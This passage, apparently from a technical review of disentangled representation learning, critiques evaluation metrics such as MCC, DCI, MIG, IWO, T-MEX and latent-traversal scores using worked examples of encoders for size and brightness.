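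Locatello and colleagues then looked for a way to choose good models without labels. Reconstruction error, the training objective and the estimated dependence between features did not consistently predict the disentanglement scores. They also took the settings that scored best in one case, applied them to other cases, and counted how often the resulting model scored at least as well as a randomly chosen one. With a new seed but the same dataset and score, it did so 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance, when both the dataset and the score were different.

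Stronger regularisation generally made the features less dependent on each other when they were sampled from the encoder, but more dependent when they were taken as the encoder's means, which is what researchers usually do. Only one method, which directly penalised correlations between the means, avoided this.

Finally, the researchers tested whether disentangled features help another model learn from fewer examples. They divided a classifier's accuracy when trained on 100 examples by its accuracy when trained on 10,000. Higher disentanglement did not reliably raise this ratio. They cautioned that few of their models were well disentangled and that they had not tested other possible benefits, such as interpretability.

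The study is a historical baseline, since its methods date from 2018 or earlier and most of its images were synthetic. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), covered more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached similar conclusions. Later methods have scored higher. Hsu and colleagues restricted each feature to ten learned values and strongly penalised large network weights. Their model averaged an InfoM of 0.76 over four datasets, compared with 0.59 for the β-VAE. But they chose each method's regularisation setting by its performance, separately for each dataset, so the result does not show how to choose a model without labels.

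### Replies to the impossibility result

The theorem applies to methods that receive only separate, unlabelled examples and assume nothing about how factors produce them. Most later work drops one of these conditions.

The most direct option is to label a small number of examples. Another is weak supervision, which supplies information about how examples relate without giving any factor values. Suppose the training data contains pairs of discs that differ in only one factor, but doesn't identify that factor. Within each pair, one feature changes in encoder A, while both change in encoder B. A method that favors fewer changed features will therefore select A, even though the two codes have the same distribution over single discs. Video can provide similar pairs if few factors change between consecutive frames. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders* applies the idea to language models, using pairs of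 texts that differ in a few unknown concepts.

Data from interventions or from different settings can also rule out some mixtures of the factors that would otherwise fit equally well. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* studies data collected after changes to factors and does not require knowing which factors changed. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) uses data from several domains and does not require the factors to be independent. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* uses the results of actions on the system.

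Structural assumptions restrict the decoder or the factors instead. For example, one can assume that each factor affects only a few pixels, or that factors change the output in perpendicular directions, as independent mechanism analysis does. Such an assumption helps only if it is true of the data and rules out the wrong solutions. Assuming perpendicular directions, for instance, is not enough to separate encoder A from encoder B. Hsu and colleagues restrict each feature to a few values, similarly assuming that real data have a simple compositional structure. They say they do not fully understand why this works, and they warn that it may suit benchmarks whose factors are discrete.

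### Orthogonality is not disentanglement

Encoder B gets the worst possible D even though size and brightness have perpendicular directions in its code. Peychev and colleagues saw something similar in models trained with β = 4, a setting meant to produce disentanglement. The position features sometimes formed a rotated or curved coordinate system whose axes were still at right angles.

Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models*, argue that such codes are just as good for many purposes. Their importance-weighted orthogonality (IWO) compares the directions on which the factors depend, regardless of where the feature axes lie. To find a factor's directions, they train a series of linear projections that remove one dimension of the code at a time, starting with the dimension that matters least for predicting that factor. The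 increase in prediction error at each step gives the weight of the direction removed. IWO is 1 minus the weighted overlap between two factors' directions. When each factor depends on a single direction, IWO equals 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between them.

A code with features s and u scores higher than encoder B on disentanglement but lower on orthogonality. Its first feature is the size alone, so the code is partly aligned with the factors, and D with a linear probe is about 0.38. Reading the brightness requires √2u − s, so the direction for brightness is (−1, √2). This has a squared cosine of 1/3 with the direction for size, which gives an IWO of 0.67. Encoder B has a D of 0 and an IWO of 1.

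Geyer and colleagues tested three downstream tasks on six datasets with six kinds of model. IWO and a companion score, which measures how few directions each factor needs, correlated more consistently with performance than MIG or DCI. This result makes sense when another model will use the code, because that model can learn to read any direction. The result matters less to someone who wants to understand or change one feature at a time, since increasing u alone makes a disc both larger and brighter.

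## Testing disentanglement scores on encoders whose quality is known

When a trained encoder gets a low disentanglement score, either the encoder mixes the factors or the score is wrong. To test the score, researchers can replace the trained encoder with a formula that computes features from factor values they choose. They know from the formula exactly how each feature depends on the factors, so any error in the score must come from the scoring method.

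### Codes built from a formula

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, by Anna Sepliarskaia and colleagues, uses this approach to find counterexamples. In the first example, two factors are uniform between −1 and 1, and each feature is the 15th power of one factor. Each feature determines its factor exactly, but the SAP score is only 0.32 because SAP fits a straight line. In another example, the β-VAE score is 0.997 even though each feature copies one of two factors at random.

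*Measuring Disentanglement*, by Marc-André Carbonneau and colleagues, varies one property of a constructed code at a time. They argue that a good score should rise in proportion to the quality of the code, tolerate noise, and give a random code the lowest value. As usually reported, the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores fail the last requirement, because guessing among K factors is right 1/K of the time. Subtracting 1/K and dividing by 1 − 1/K corrects this. Carbonneau and colleagues also point out that all the scores assume independent factors, although factors in real data are rarely independent. In photographs of fruit, for example, colour depends on the type of fruit.

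*Who Guards the Guardians?*, by Shruti Joshi and colleagues, varies both the code and the way the factors depend on each other. Its running example is a circuit in which current flows through a resistor and heats it. The factors are temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. A thermostat could make temperature and current correlated while each still varies partly on its own. Other dependencies are exact, since resistance is a linear function of temperature and voltage is the product of current and resistance. Only two of the four factors can therefore vary freely.

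The second axis is how the encoder arranges the factors:

| Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|
| One factor per feature, rescaled | 2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V |
| One factor per feature, through a curve | tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V |
| Linear mixture | Every feature is a weighted sum of all four factors |
| Fewer features than factors | T, I |
| Several features per factor | The sine and cosine of each factor |
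| No information | Random numbers |

Joshi and colleagues call a score misspecified if its assumptions do not match the factors or the encoder. Collecting more data does not remove the resulting error. Unless they state otherwise, their tests use five factors and 1,000 samples, and they average the results over five random seeds. For scores that need a probe, they train it on 80% of the samples and test it on the rest.

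They focus on three scores: MCC, D from DCI, and the R² of a probe that predicts the factors from the whole code. These were also the scores they found most often in 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on related methods for recovering hidden factors. MCC appeared in 25 of the papers, R² in 9 and DCI in 2.

### Correlated factors

Suppose a code for the discs has the features 2s + b and s + 2b. Size and brightness still have variance 1, but now they have a correlation of ρ. The covariance of s with the first feature is 2 + ρ, and the variance of that feature is 4 + 1 + 4ρ. The correlation between them is therefore

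(2 + ρ) / √(5 + 4ρ).

By symmetry, b has the same correlation with the second feature. The other pairing gives (1 + 2ρ)/√(5 + 4ρ), which is always smaller in absolute value, so the MCC equals the first expression. The MCC is 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 for independent factors and 2.9/√8.6 ≈ 0.99 when ρ = 0.9.

The encoder has not changed, so making a disc one unit brighter without changing its size still raises the first feature by 1 and the second by 2. The MCC rises because brightness is now almost perfectly correlated with size, so almost any positive mixture of the two correlates strongly with both. As ρ falls from 0 towards −1, the MCC first drops to 0.87 at ρ = −0.5 and then rises towards 1.

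Joshi and colleagues found MCC values of up to 0.97 for entangled encoders, and the bias grew with the number of factors. At high correlations, these encoders scored almost the same as perfect ones.

The next table compares the scores on three codes for the discs. D assumes a linear probe that divides importance equally between identical features.

| Features | Correlation of s and b | MCC | R² | D |
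|---|---|---|---|---|
| s and b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s and b | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2s + b and s + 2b | 0 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 2s + b and s + 2b | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.08 |
| s + b, stored twice | 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |
| s + b, stored twice | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0 |

R² is 1 for the second code at both correlations. Like informativeness in DCI, it shows that no information is missing, but it doesn't show whether individual features mix factors.

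The last code discards the difference between size and brightness. R² shows this loss clearly when the factors are independent. At a correlation of 0.9, that difference varies little, so R² rises to 0.95 even though the code still discards it. Joshi and colleagues' claim that R² is robust to correlation holds only for codes that keep all the information.

D doesn't change with the correlation ρ in these examples, because the probe always recovers size as two-thirds of the first feature minus one-third of the second. However, D is close to zero for the second code, even though each of its features follows one factor more than the other. Joshi and colleagues also found that D fell to near zero under moderate mixing in larger codes. A low D therefore doesn't show whether a code mixes the factors somewhat or carries no information about them.

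Correlated factors can also lower the score of a perfect code. Suppose size and brightness each take two equally common values and agree on 95% of discs, a correlation of 0.9. Encoder A's brightness feature then carries 0.71 bits of information about size. MIG subtracts this from the 1 bit carried by the size feature, so the score falls from 1 to 0.29. In the experiments with five or more factors, MIG for a perfect code fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99.

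Two papers can also report very different MCC values for the same features because they pair features with factors differently. The standard definition uses each feature at most once, but some implementations take each factor's highest correlation with any feature. If one feature is s + b and the other is pure noise, then at ρ = 0.9 the standard MCC is 0.49 and the looser version gives 0.97.

### Missing and redundant factors

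A code can also get a perfect score after losing most of the factors. Joshi and colleagues started with ten independent factors and removed features until only one remained. MCC stayed at 1 because their version averages only over the matched pairs. Dividing by the number of factors instead would give the one-feature code a score of 0.1.

They also prove that D stays at 1. If no feature predicts a factor, every importance for that factor is zero, so it adds nothing to the score. The remaining feature is important only for its own factor and has a D of 1. Sepliarskaia and colleagues had found a milder case, in which one feature has importances of 1 and 0 for two factors and the other has importances of 0.01 and 0.09. The code contains very little information about the second factor, but D is 0.96 because the first feature has over 90% of the weight.

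The paper's results for D are inconsistent. Its summary and its proof give a perfect D after nine of ten factors are lost, but in its description of a more detailed experiment, D declines steadily. The cause may be how the calculation scales the importances. The proof leaves the importances of a lost factor at zero. Other versions of DCI rescale each factor's importances to add up to 1, which turns small chance values into large ones. If only one feature were left, it would get an importance of 1 for all ten factors, and D would be 0. A paper that reports D should therefore state whether it rescales the importances.

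R² does detect the loss. With one of ten independent factors left, it is about 0.1.

However, a code can leave out a factor without losing information. In the circuit, a code with only temperature and current is complete, because these two determine resistance and voltage. Whether a code should represent all four factors or just these two depends on what it is for. Redundant factors also occur in benchmarks with realistic images. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) generates physical and robotic scenes by sampling some variables, such as mass and position, and deriving others from physical laws.

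Joshi and colleagues tested whether the scores reflect such redundancy. When one factor was the cube of another, dropping the cube hardly changed R² or D, because a nonlinear probe could compute it from the other factor. With a linear probe, R² for the cube would have been only 0.6 if the other factor was normally distributed.

When the dropped factor depended on two others together, as voltage does on current and resistance, the scores fell as if the code had lost information. The paper concludes that no existing score detects this kind of redundancy. This seems to be a limit of the probe rather than of R², since a probe that could multiply two features would predict the voltage exactly.

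Redundancy also lowers D for perfect codes. If temperature and resistance each have their own feature, either feature predicts both factors, and a probe can split its weight between them in any way. The experiments showed this drop in D, which persisted with more data but shrank as the number of factors grew.

### More features than factors

SAEs usually have many more features than the researcher has known factors, which can raise the MCC. Suppose eight features point in evenly spaced directions in the plane of size and brightness. Neighbouring directions are 22.5° apart, so each axis has a feature within 11.25° of it. If the factors are independent, the MCC is at least 0.98, even though at least six of the eight features mix size and brightness. Encoder B, which has only two features, scored 0.71.

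Extra features can raise D as well. Suppose the features are s + b, s − b, 2s + b and s + 2b. A probe could compute the size s from the first two features and the brightness b from the last two. Each feature would then be important for only one factor, and D would be 1 even though all four features mix the factors. Another probe could use the same features differently, which could make D much lower.

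Joshi and colleagues saw D rise in this way for linear mixtures, from about 0.42 with 1.5 features per factor to about 0.80 with ten. At two features per factor, with 20 factors and 1,600 samples, D and MCC still separated the mixed codes from the unmixed ones. The problem therefore depends on the number of extra features, and it is likely to matter more for SAEs than for most VAEs.

MCC can also be too low for a code with extra features. When two features encoded the sine and cosine of a factor, MCC was about 0.85, because neither feature is a linear function of the factor. MCC fell to about 0.65 when ten features shared each factor. D stayed near 1, because a nonlinear probe could combine the right features and none of them depended on more than one factor.

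The paper's summary describes R² as robust to extra features, but the score fell sharply for codes that added nonlinear mixtures of several factors. A code with rescaled copies of each factor was the only one for which every score stayed stable.

### Random codes

A score for random numbers should be close to zero. MCC is not, because it searches for the best match among many features. If a feature and a factor are unrelated, their correlation over n samples is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. The largest absolute value among m such correlations is about

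√(2 log m / n),

where log is the natural logarithm. When features greatly outnumber factors, each factor can be paired with nearly its best match, so the average over factors is about this large too.

In the experiments, a random code had an MCC of about 0.3 with a tenth as many features as samples, about 0.83 with half as many, and about 0.95 with equal numbers. The paper gives the formula's values for these cases as 0.21, 0.48 and 0.68, and attributes the difference to approximations that work poorly for few features and few samples.

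Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when the ratio of features to samples exceeds about 0.1. That rule is a rough guide, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the number of features, not on the ratio. Ten features with 100 samples give 0.21, while 1,000 features with 10,000 samples have the same ratio but give 0.04. For activations with 4,096 dimensions and 400 samples, the ratio is about 10 and the formula gives 0.20. The measured values were well above those the formula gives, so researchers should compute the score of a random code instead of relying on either rule.

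D rose moderately for random codes, but R² stayed close to zero because it is measured on held-out samples, so chance matches in the training samples do not raise it.

### Testing each dependence with the other factors fixed

Several of these failures arise because correlation does not show which factor a feature depends on. To address this, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose a score, Test-based Measurement Exclusivity (T-MEX), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* A researcher first specifies which factors each feature should depend on. A statistical test then checks whether each feature is still related to each factor once all the other factors are fixed. T-MEX is the number of test results that disagree with the specification, so lower is better.

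Suppose size and brightness have a correlation of 0.9. Encoder A's size feature then correlates strongly with brightness, but it is constant among discs of the same size, so the test finds no dependence on brightness. In the code with features 2s + b and s + 2b, both features vary with brightness among discs of the same size and with size among discs of the same brightness. If the specification is one factor per feature and the tests make no mistakes, T-MEX is 0 for encoder A and 2 for the mixture, for any correlation ρ strictly between −1 and 1.

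But these tests can give false positives. A perfect code with ten features and ten factors has 90 pairs in which a test should find no dependence. If the false positive rate is α, an average of 90α of those tests will find one anyway, which is 4.5 errors at the usual α of 0.05. Yao and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold when there are many tests, but this makes real dependences harder to detect. High correlations between factors also make them harder to detect. When size and brightness have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, only 19% of the variance in brightness remains among discs of the same size.

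T-MEX fails completely for some redundant factors. Among circuits with the same resistance, temperature does not vary, so no test can find that a temperature feature depends on temperature. Resistance likewise does not vary among circuits with the same temperature, so a perfect pair of features would get two errors. T-MEX also does not measure the strength of a dependence, so a feature's slight dependence on another factor may go undetected with 1,000 samples but count as a full error with a million.

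Yao and colleagues tested T-MEX on the practical task of estimating how strongly one variable affects another while adjusting for a hidden third variable, the confounder. An encoder had to recover the confounder from a nonlinear mixture of three hidden factors. They compared a well-trained encoder, a poorly trained one, and a version of the well-trained encoder with the other two factors mixed in.

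| Encoder | Mean T-MEX | R² for the confounder | R² for the other two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Poorly trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 and 0.87 |
| Deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 and 0.66 |

Here R² measures how well the learned feature predicts each factor separately. The well-trained feature predicts the other two factors quite well only because they correlate with the confounder. The mixed feature has a high R² for the confounder and lower values for the other factors, so it might look acceptable judged by R², but T-MEX correctly detects both added factors. The error in the estimated effect rose with the T-MEX score, which is encouraging, but the comparison covers only three encoders.

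A larger test used videos of ants, some of which the experimenters had exposed to a treatment. The models had to recognise grooming so that researchers could estimate the treatment's effect on it. Yao and colleagues trained 2,400 models and kept those that were more than 80% accurate. Models with a T-MEX of 0 had smaller errors in the estimated effect than those with a T-MEX of 1 (p = 0.0047). Researchers could not tell from accuracy alone whether a model's predictions also depended on the treatment in ways unrelated to grooming.

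Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, turn the definition of disentanglement directly into a distance. They call a code disentangled if each feature is a function of only its corresponding factor, for every combination of factor values. The distance measures how far a code is from the nearest disentangled code, and it is zero only if the code is itself disentangled.

Suppose s and b are each 0 or 1. The function of s closest to 2s + b has the values 0.5 and 2.5. It is always off by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25. The feature s + 2b has the same error when approximated by a function of b, for a total of 0.5. If we average over all four combinations equally, correlation between the factors has no effect. If we average over data in which s and b agree 95% of the time, the total falls to about 0.10, so correlation affects the result again. The distance also depends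 on the scale of the features, so codes can be compared only on a common scale.

### What to report beside a score

A researcher can detect each failure with a suitable comparison. Shuffling the factor values among the inputs and scoring the code again gives the score that chance alone produces. Joshi and colleagues recommend using a random or constant code for this, but shuffling has the advantage of leaving the features unchanged, including how rarely they are active, which matters for SAEs.

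For MCC, it also helps to choose the pairs on one half of the samples and measure the correlations on the other half. A random code then has an expected MCC of about √(2/(πn)), where n is the number of samples in the second half. For n = 500 this is 0.04, regardless of the number of features. If the same samples are used for both steps, the formula for 4,096 features gives 0.18.

Applying a score to the true factors shows the highest value it can reach on the data. This maximum may be below 1, as it was for MIG in Joshi and colleagues' experiments, even when the factors were independent.

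When factors are correlated, researchers also need to compare the encoder with a known mixture of the true factors. Suppose an encoder trained on discs with ρ = 0.9 has an MCC of 0.97. The mixture 2s + b and s + 2b scores 0.99 on the same data, so 0.97 doesn't show that the encoder has separated size from brightness. If researchers can generate new data, they can also test the trained encoder on discs whose size and brightness are independent, where the mixture's MCC falls to 0.89. The encoder may behave differently on combinations that were rare in training, which is also useful to know.

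Reporting R² for each factor, not only the average, shows which factors the code has lost. Predicting each factor from the others shows whether any are redundant, provided the probe is flexible enough to find the relationship. When codes differ in size, scoring them again with equal numbers of features shows how much of the difference in their scores comes from the extra features.

These comparisons cannot show how often the failures affect published results. Joshi and colleagues did not test discrete factors or encoders with random outputs, such as VAE encoders, and left a systematic study of trained encoders to future work.

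## Latent traversal: how large and how consistent a feature's effect is

A latent traversal changes one feature step by step, holds the others fixed, and decodes the result at each step. Researchers mostly judge traversals by eye. The usual criterion, stated in *Disentangling Latent Factors of Variational Auto-Encoder with Whitening* (2018), is that changing one feature should change only one factor of the generated images. This is harder to quantify, because an effect can be large but vary between inputs, or be consistent across inputs but involve several attributes.

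### Running a traversal

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose some base inputs and encode them. For an image generator that has no encoder, draw random codes instead.
2. Choose a range for the feature and a number of steps.
3. For each base input, set the feature to each value in turn, keep the other features fixed, and decode.
4. Measure every output or attribute at each step and summarise how it changed.

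An output is one number that the decoder produces, such as a pixel's value or a gene's expression. An attribute is something measured from the outputs, such as the size of a disc in a picture. Ablation is a traversal with a single step, which sets the feature to zero.

For the discs, a unit step in encoder A's first feature raises the size by 1 and does not change the brightness. In encoder B, a unit step in u raises the size and brightness by 0.71 each, and a unit step in v raises the size by 0.71 and lowers the brightness by 0.71. Both decoders are linear, so these changes are the same for every disc and both encoders are perfectly consistent. They differ only in how many attributes each step changes.

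A factor is independently controllable if someone can change it without changing the others. Under A, changing one feature is enough. B also allows full control over both factors, but only by changing both features together. For example, raising the brightness by 1 at a fixed size requires raising u by 0.71 and lowering v by 0.71.

### Magnitude, concentration and consistency

Let dᵢⱼ be the change in attribute j of base input i when the feature rises by a fixed step, with each attribute in units of its own standard deviation. We can then define three quantities:

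- The magnitude for attribute j is the average of |dᵢⱼ| over the base inputs.
- The concentration is the largest magnitude divided by the sum of the magnitudes for all attributes.
- The consistency for attribute j is (mean of dᵢⱼ)² / (mean of dᵢⱼ²). It is 1 if the change is the same for every base input and 0 if the changes cancel.

| Effect of a unit step | Largest magnitude | Concentration | Consistency for size |
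|---|---|---|---|
| Size +1 (encoder A) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Size +0.71, brightness +0.71 (encoder B) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Size +0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Size +1 on half the discs, −1 on the other half | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row describes a decoder whose size output is f₁·sign(f₂). Raising f₁ makes a disc larger when f₂ is positive and smaller when f₂ is negative, so enlarging a disc with f₁ requires knowing the sign of f₂.

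A feature's consistency depends on which attribute we measure. In the earlier rectangle example, an extra unit of width adds as many dark pixels as the rectangle is high. For heights of 1, 2 and 3, the changes are 1, 2 and 3 pixels, and the consistency is 2²/(14/3) ≈ 0.86. If we measure width instead, the same feature has a consistency of 1.

A paired Cohen's d, the mean change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, measures an effect's consistency but not its magnitude. With a linear decoder, every base input changes by the same amount, so the standard deviation is zero and d is infinite, however small the effect. A feature that changes the size by 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.001 gets a d of 10, while one that changes it by 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gets 2. The consistency defined above equals d²/(1 + d²), so it stays finite, but it doesn't measure magnitude either.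 Dividing the mean change by the attribute's standard deviation across the data would measure the effect's average magnitude, and a linear decoder doesn't make that denominator zero.

### A variance for each feature and output

Lang and colleagues turn traversals into numbers with a method called Feature Variance Heterogeneity via Latent Traversal (FVH-LT). The "feature" in this name is an output variable, such as the alcohol content of a wine. For each base input and each feature k of the code, the method works as follows:

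1. Fix the other features at a random draw from the encoder's distribution for that input.
2. Set feature k to L equally spaced values (usually 1,000 in the paper's experiments).
3. Decode each value and compute the variance of every output over the L values.

It then averages the variances over the base inputs, and again over several training runs. This gives a matrix with one entry for each feature-output pair, which the paper displays as a heatmap.

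If the decoder g is roughly linear over a range from −a to a around the base value, the entry for output j and feature k is about

(∂gⱼ/∂zₖ)² × a²L(L + 1) / (3(L − 1)²).

The first term is the squared derivative of the decoder, averaged over the base inputs, and the second is the variance of the traversal values. With a = 2 and five steps, the values are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and their variance is 2.5. Encoder A's size feature gets 2.5 for size and 0 for brightness. Each of encoder B's features gets the same total, split into 1.25 for size and 1.25 for brightness.

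The approximation can fail badly when the response is curved. Suppose an output equals z² and the base value is 0. The derivative there is 0, so the formula gives a variance of 0, but the decoded values are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which have a variance of 3.5. This error affects only the formula, since the method computes the variance from the decoded values.

A more serious limitation is that variance doesn't depend on the direction of a change. For the output f₁·sign(f₂), traversing f₁ over the same five values gives a variance of 2.5 on every base input, although the mean signed effect is zero if f₂ is positive as often as negative. Averaging over base inputs also removes information about how common an effect is. An output that moves by 10 units per step on 1% of the inputs gets the same score as one that moves by 1 unit on all of them. FVH-LT therefore measures how large a feature's effect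 is and, by comparing outputs, how concentrated it is, but not how consistent it is. Recording the signed average slope for each base input would add the missing information with almost no extra computation.

### Ranges and units

For a linear decoder, doubling the range quadruples the variance. If an output has upper and lower limits, the variance eventually stops growing. A pixel value between 0 and 1, for example, cannot have a variance much above 0.25.

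Lang and colleagues used a different range for almost every kind of data. They moved each feature by up to 1 on either side of its encoded mean for photographs of faces, and by up to 5 for the real tabular data. For handwritten digits, the range was −2 to 2. With a linear decoder, moving a feature by up to 5 gives 25 times the variance of moving it by up to 1, so a raw score is hard to interpret without knowing the range.

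The result of a traversal depends on the feature's unit as well as the range. Suppose an encoder stores 10s instead of the size s, and its decoder divides by 10. The code carries the same information, but a unit step changes the size by 0.1 instead of 1, and a traversal over the same range gives a hundredth of the variance. Taking steps in units of the feature's standard deviation across the data removes this dependence. The gene-expression package interscale does the equivalent for linear decoders by multiplying each decoder weight by the feature's standard deviation and dividing by the gene's. The feature 10s has a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 10, so their product is 1, the same as for s.

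In a VAE, a feature has another standard deviation, which describes the encoder's uncertainty about a single input. For their simulated datasets, Lang and colleagues set the half-width of the traversal to 15 of these standard deviations, which gives less precise features a higher variance. If two features have the same spread across the data and the same effect on the output per unit of change, but uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.3, their half-widths are 1.5 and 4.5, and the second has nine times the variance.

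### Matching features across training runs

Feature 1 in one training run may correspond to feature 3 in the next, so averaging the matrices directly would mix unrelated features. Lang and colleagues first align them with a greedy procedure:

1. In each run, divide the features into informative and uninformative ones, according to how far the encoder's distributions depart from the prior.
2. Take the run with the most informative features as the reference.
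3. Correlate the matrix row of every informative feature in the reference with that of every informative feature in another run.
4. Match the pair with the highest correlation, set it aside, and repeat until no correlation exceeds a threshold (0.5 in most experiments).
5. Match whatever is left at random.

The first step can be clear-cut. In one run on handwritten digits, seven of the 15 features had an average divergence from the prior of about 8, and the other eight had an average of about 0.003.

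Greedy matching can miss the best overall assignment. Suppose one reference feature has correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with two features of another run, and a second reference feature has correlations of 0.8 and 0.1 with the same two. Greedy matching selects the pair with correlation 0.9 first, which leaves a pair with correlation 0.1. The other assignment would give two pairs with correlation 0.8. Lang and colleagues leave a comparison with other matching methods to future work. They note that finding the best complete assignment would also force matches between uninformative features.

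The random matches in the last step can also blur the average. If only three of ten runs learned a factor, its row averages three relevant rows with seven others. The separation index below comes from the averaged matrix, so the paper gives one value per model and doesn't show how much the index varies between runs.

### The separation index

The latent space separation index summarises the matrix in one number between 0 and 1. Let aₖ be feature k's row, and let ‖·‖ be the sum of absolute values. The main part of the index is

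Σ ‖aₖ − aₗ‖ / Σ (‖aₖ‖ + ‖aₗ‖),

where both sums run over all pairs of features k and l. It is 1 if no two features affect the same output, and 0 if all the rows are identical.

The index is this ratio multiplied by two corrections, both based on the p largest entries of the matrix, where p is the number of outputs. The first correction is the share of outputs with at least one of these entries. The second is (K_eff − 1)/(K_max − 1), capped at 1. K_eff is the effective number of features that share the large entries, which equals m if m features share them evenly, and K_max is the largest number of informative features in any run. If one feature has all the large entries, the index is 0.

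Encoder A has an index of 1, and encoder B has an index of 0. An encoder that rotates the two factors by 30° gets 0.5, which is more informative than its FactorVAE score of 1.

However, the index can rise when a code has unused features. The sums include pairs of a working feature and an unused one, which count as perfectly separated because the unused feature's row is zero. Adding four unused features to encoder B makes the ratio 0.8 and leaves the corrections at 1, so the index rises from 0 to 0.8. For the 30° rotation, it rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The paper defines a second version, for data with known factors, that leaves out the surplus features. When the factors are unknown, restricting the sums to informative features would have a similar effect.

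Like compositional contrast, the index depends on what the outputs are. If the outputs were u and v, A would score 0. In images, a feature for an object's horizontal position and another for its vertical position change many of the same pixels, so they would score poorly even if each tracked exactly one factor.

This probably explains some of the low values on images. The paper's own model, bfVAE, had an index of 0.116 on photographs of faces, although Lang and colleagues could describe individual features as controlling sex, hair, skin tone and lighting, head direction, or the background. On handwritten digits, its index was 0.184. One digit feature turned a slanted 1 into a 3 and also changed the slant, so a person might reasonably say that it mixes two factors. A heatmap of pixel variances shows where the image changed but cannot separate these two effects.

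Latent traversals can be easier to interpret on tabular data because each output has a name. In a dataset of white wines, one feature mainly changed chlorides and another mainly changed volatile acidity. A third changed density, alcohol, residual sugar and total sulphur dioxide. Alcohol lowers a wine's density and sugar raises it, so an effect spread over several outputs may reflect one underlying property.

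### Agreement with scores that use labels

Lang and colleagues could compare the index with label-based scores on only two of their seven datasets, both simulated with a factor analysis model. The smaller has 15 outputs and four known factors. The table gives results for six kinds of VAE, including two DIP-VAEs, which penalise covariance between features.

| Model | Separation index | β-VAE score | FactorVAE score |
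|---|---|---|---|
| bfVAE | 0.891 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| FactorVAE | 0.807 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.633 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.544 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.498 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| β-VAE | 0.366 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The paper's table does not support its claim that the relationship is consistently monotonic, meaning that a higher index always goes with higher label-based scores. The β-VAE has the lowest index but the third-highest FactorVAE score, and DIP-VAE-I has the third-highest index but the lowest score on the β-VAE metric. The index's rank correlations with the two scores are about 0.66 and 0.64, based on only six models. The same two models rank highest on all three measures.

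On the larger dataset, with 100 outputs and six factors, five of the six models had label-based scores of 0.99 or 1.00, so these scores barely distinguished them. The β-VAE was clearly the worst on both the label-based score and the index, with an index of 0.252 compared with at least 0.866 for the others. This β-VAE was unusual because its penalty weight β was 0.05, far weaker than in an ordinary VAE.

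A factor analysis model is also linear, so these tests do not cover decoders whose effects vary between inputs, where a variance score is most likely to be misleading. The index also depends on the source of the matrix. Lang and colleagues computed the index from traversals and from a sparse linear regression of each feature on the inputs. For the β-VAE on the smaller dataset, the index was 0.366 with the traversals and 0.906 with the regression.

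### Images: location and perceptual distance

For images, consistency can also mean that a feature always changes the same part of the picture. In *Where and What?*, Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021) study generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns random codes into images. They assume a feature is easier to interpret if it consistently affects one area, as a feature for a person's fringe should affect the top of the face. They build this into training, rather than scoring it, by adding a module to the generator that lets each feature change the image only inside a mask made of a few soft-edged rectangles.

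The assumption doesn't suit all data. On dSprites, where a shape can be anywhere in the image, the constraint lowered the average FactorVAE score from 83.5 to 81.5 out of 100. The standard deviations across ten runs were 6.9 and 5.4, so the drop is within the normal variation between runs, but Zhu and colleagues left the module out for that dataset. A fixed location also doesn't guarantee a consistent effect, since a feature confined to the mouth could produce a smile on one face and a frown on another.

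The same paper does propose a score, traversal perceptual length. Each feature is moved from −4 to 4 in small steps, and its length is the sum of the differences between successive images, measured with VGG16, an image-recognition network. The score is the total length of all features above a small threshold. A lower score is supposed to indicate simpler features.

Zhu and colleagues tested this idea on a generator with one feature for wall colour and one for floor colour. They rotated the two axes, as encoder B rotates size and brightness, and found that the total length was lowest when the axes lined up with the two colours.

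Whether such a score can detect a rotation depends on the distance measure. If the distance between two discs is the sum of the absolute changes in size and brightness, a unit step has length 1 in encoder A and 1.41 in encoder B, so A scores better. With Euclidean distance, both steps have length 1, so the encoders score the same. The result with VGG16 therefore depends partly on VGG16 itself. On photographs of faces, a feature that changed colour saturation had a very small length, which the paper attributes to the network's greater sensitivity to high-level content.

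The comparison with label-based scores covered 1,800 models that Locatello and colleagues had trained on dSprites, making it much larger than the comparison for the separation index.

| Models included | D from DCI | MIG | FactorVAE score | β-VAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| More than four active features | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

These rank correlations are much better in the second row because the filter removes models that leave out some factors. Such models have fewer features to traverse, so their total length is short. However, the cutoff was easier to choose because dSprites is known to have five factors. Zhu and colleagues suggest filtering by image quality when the number is unknown.

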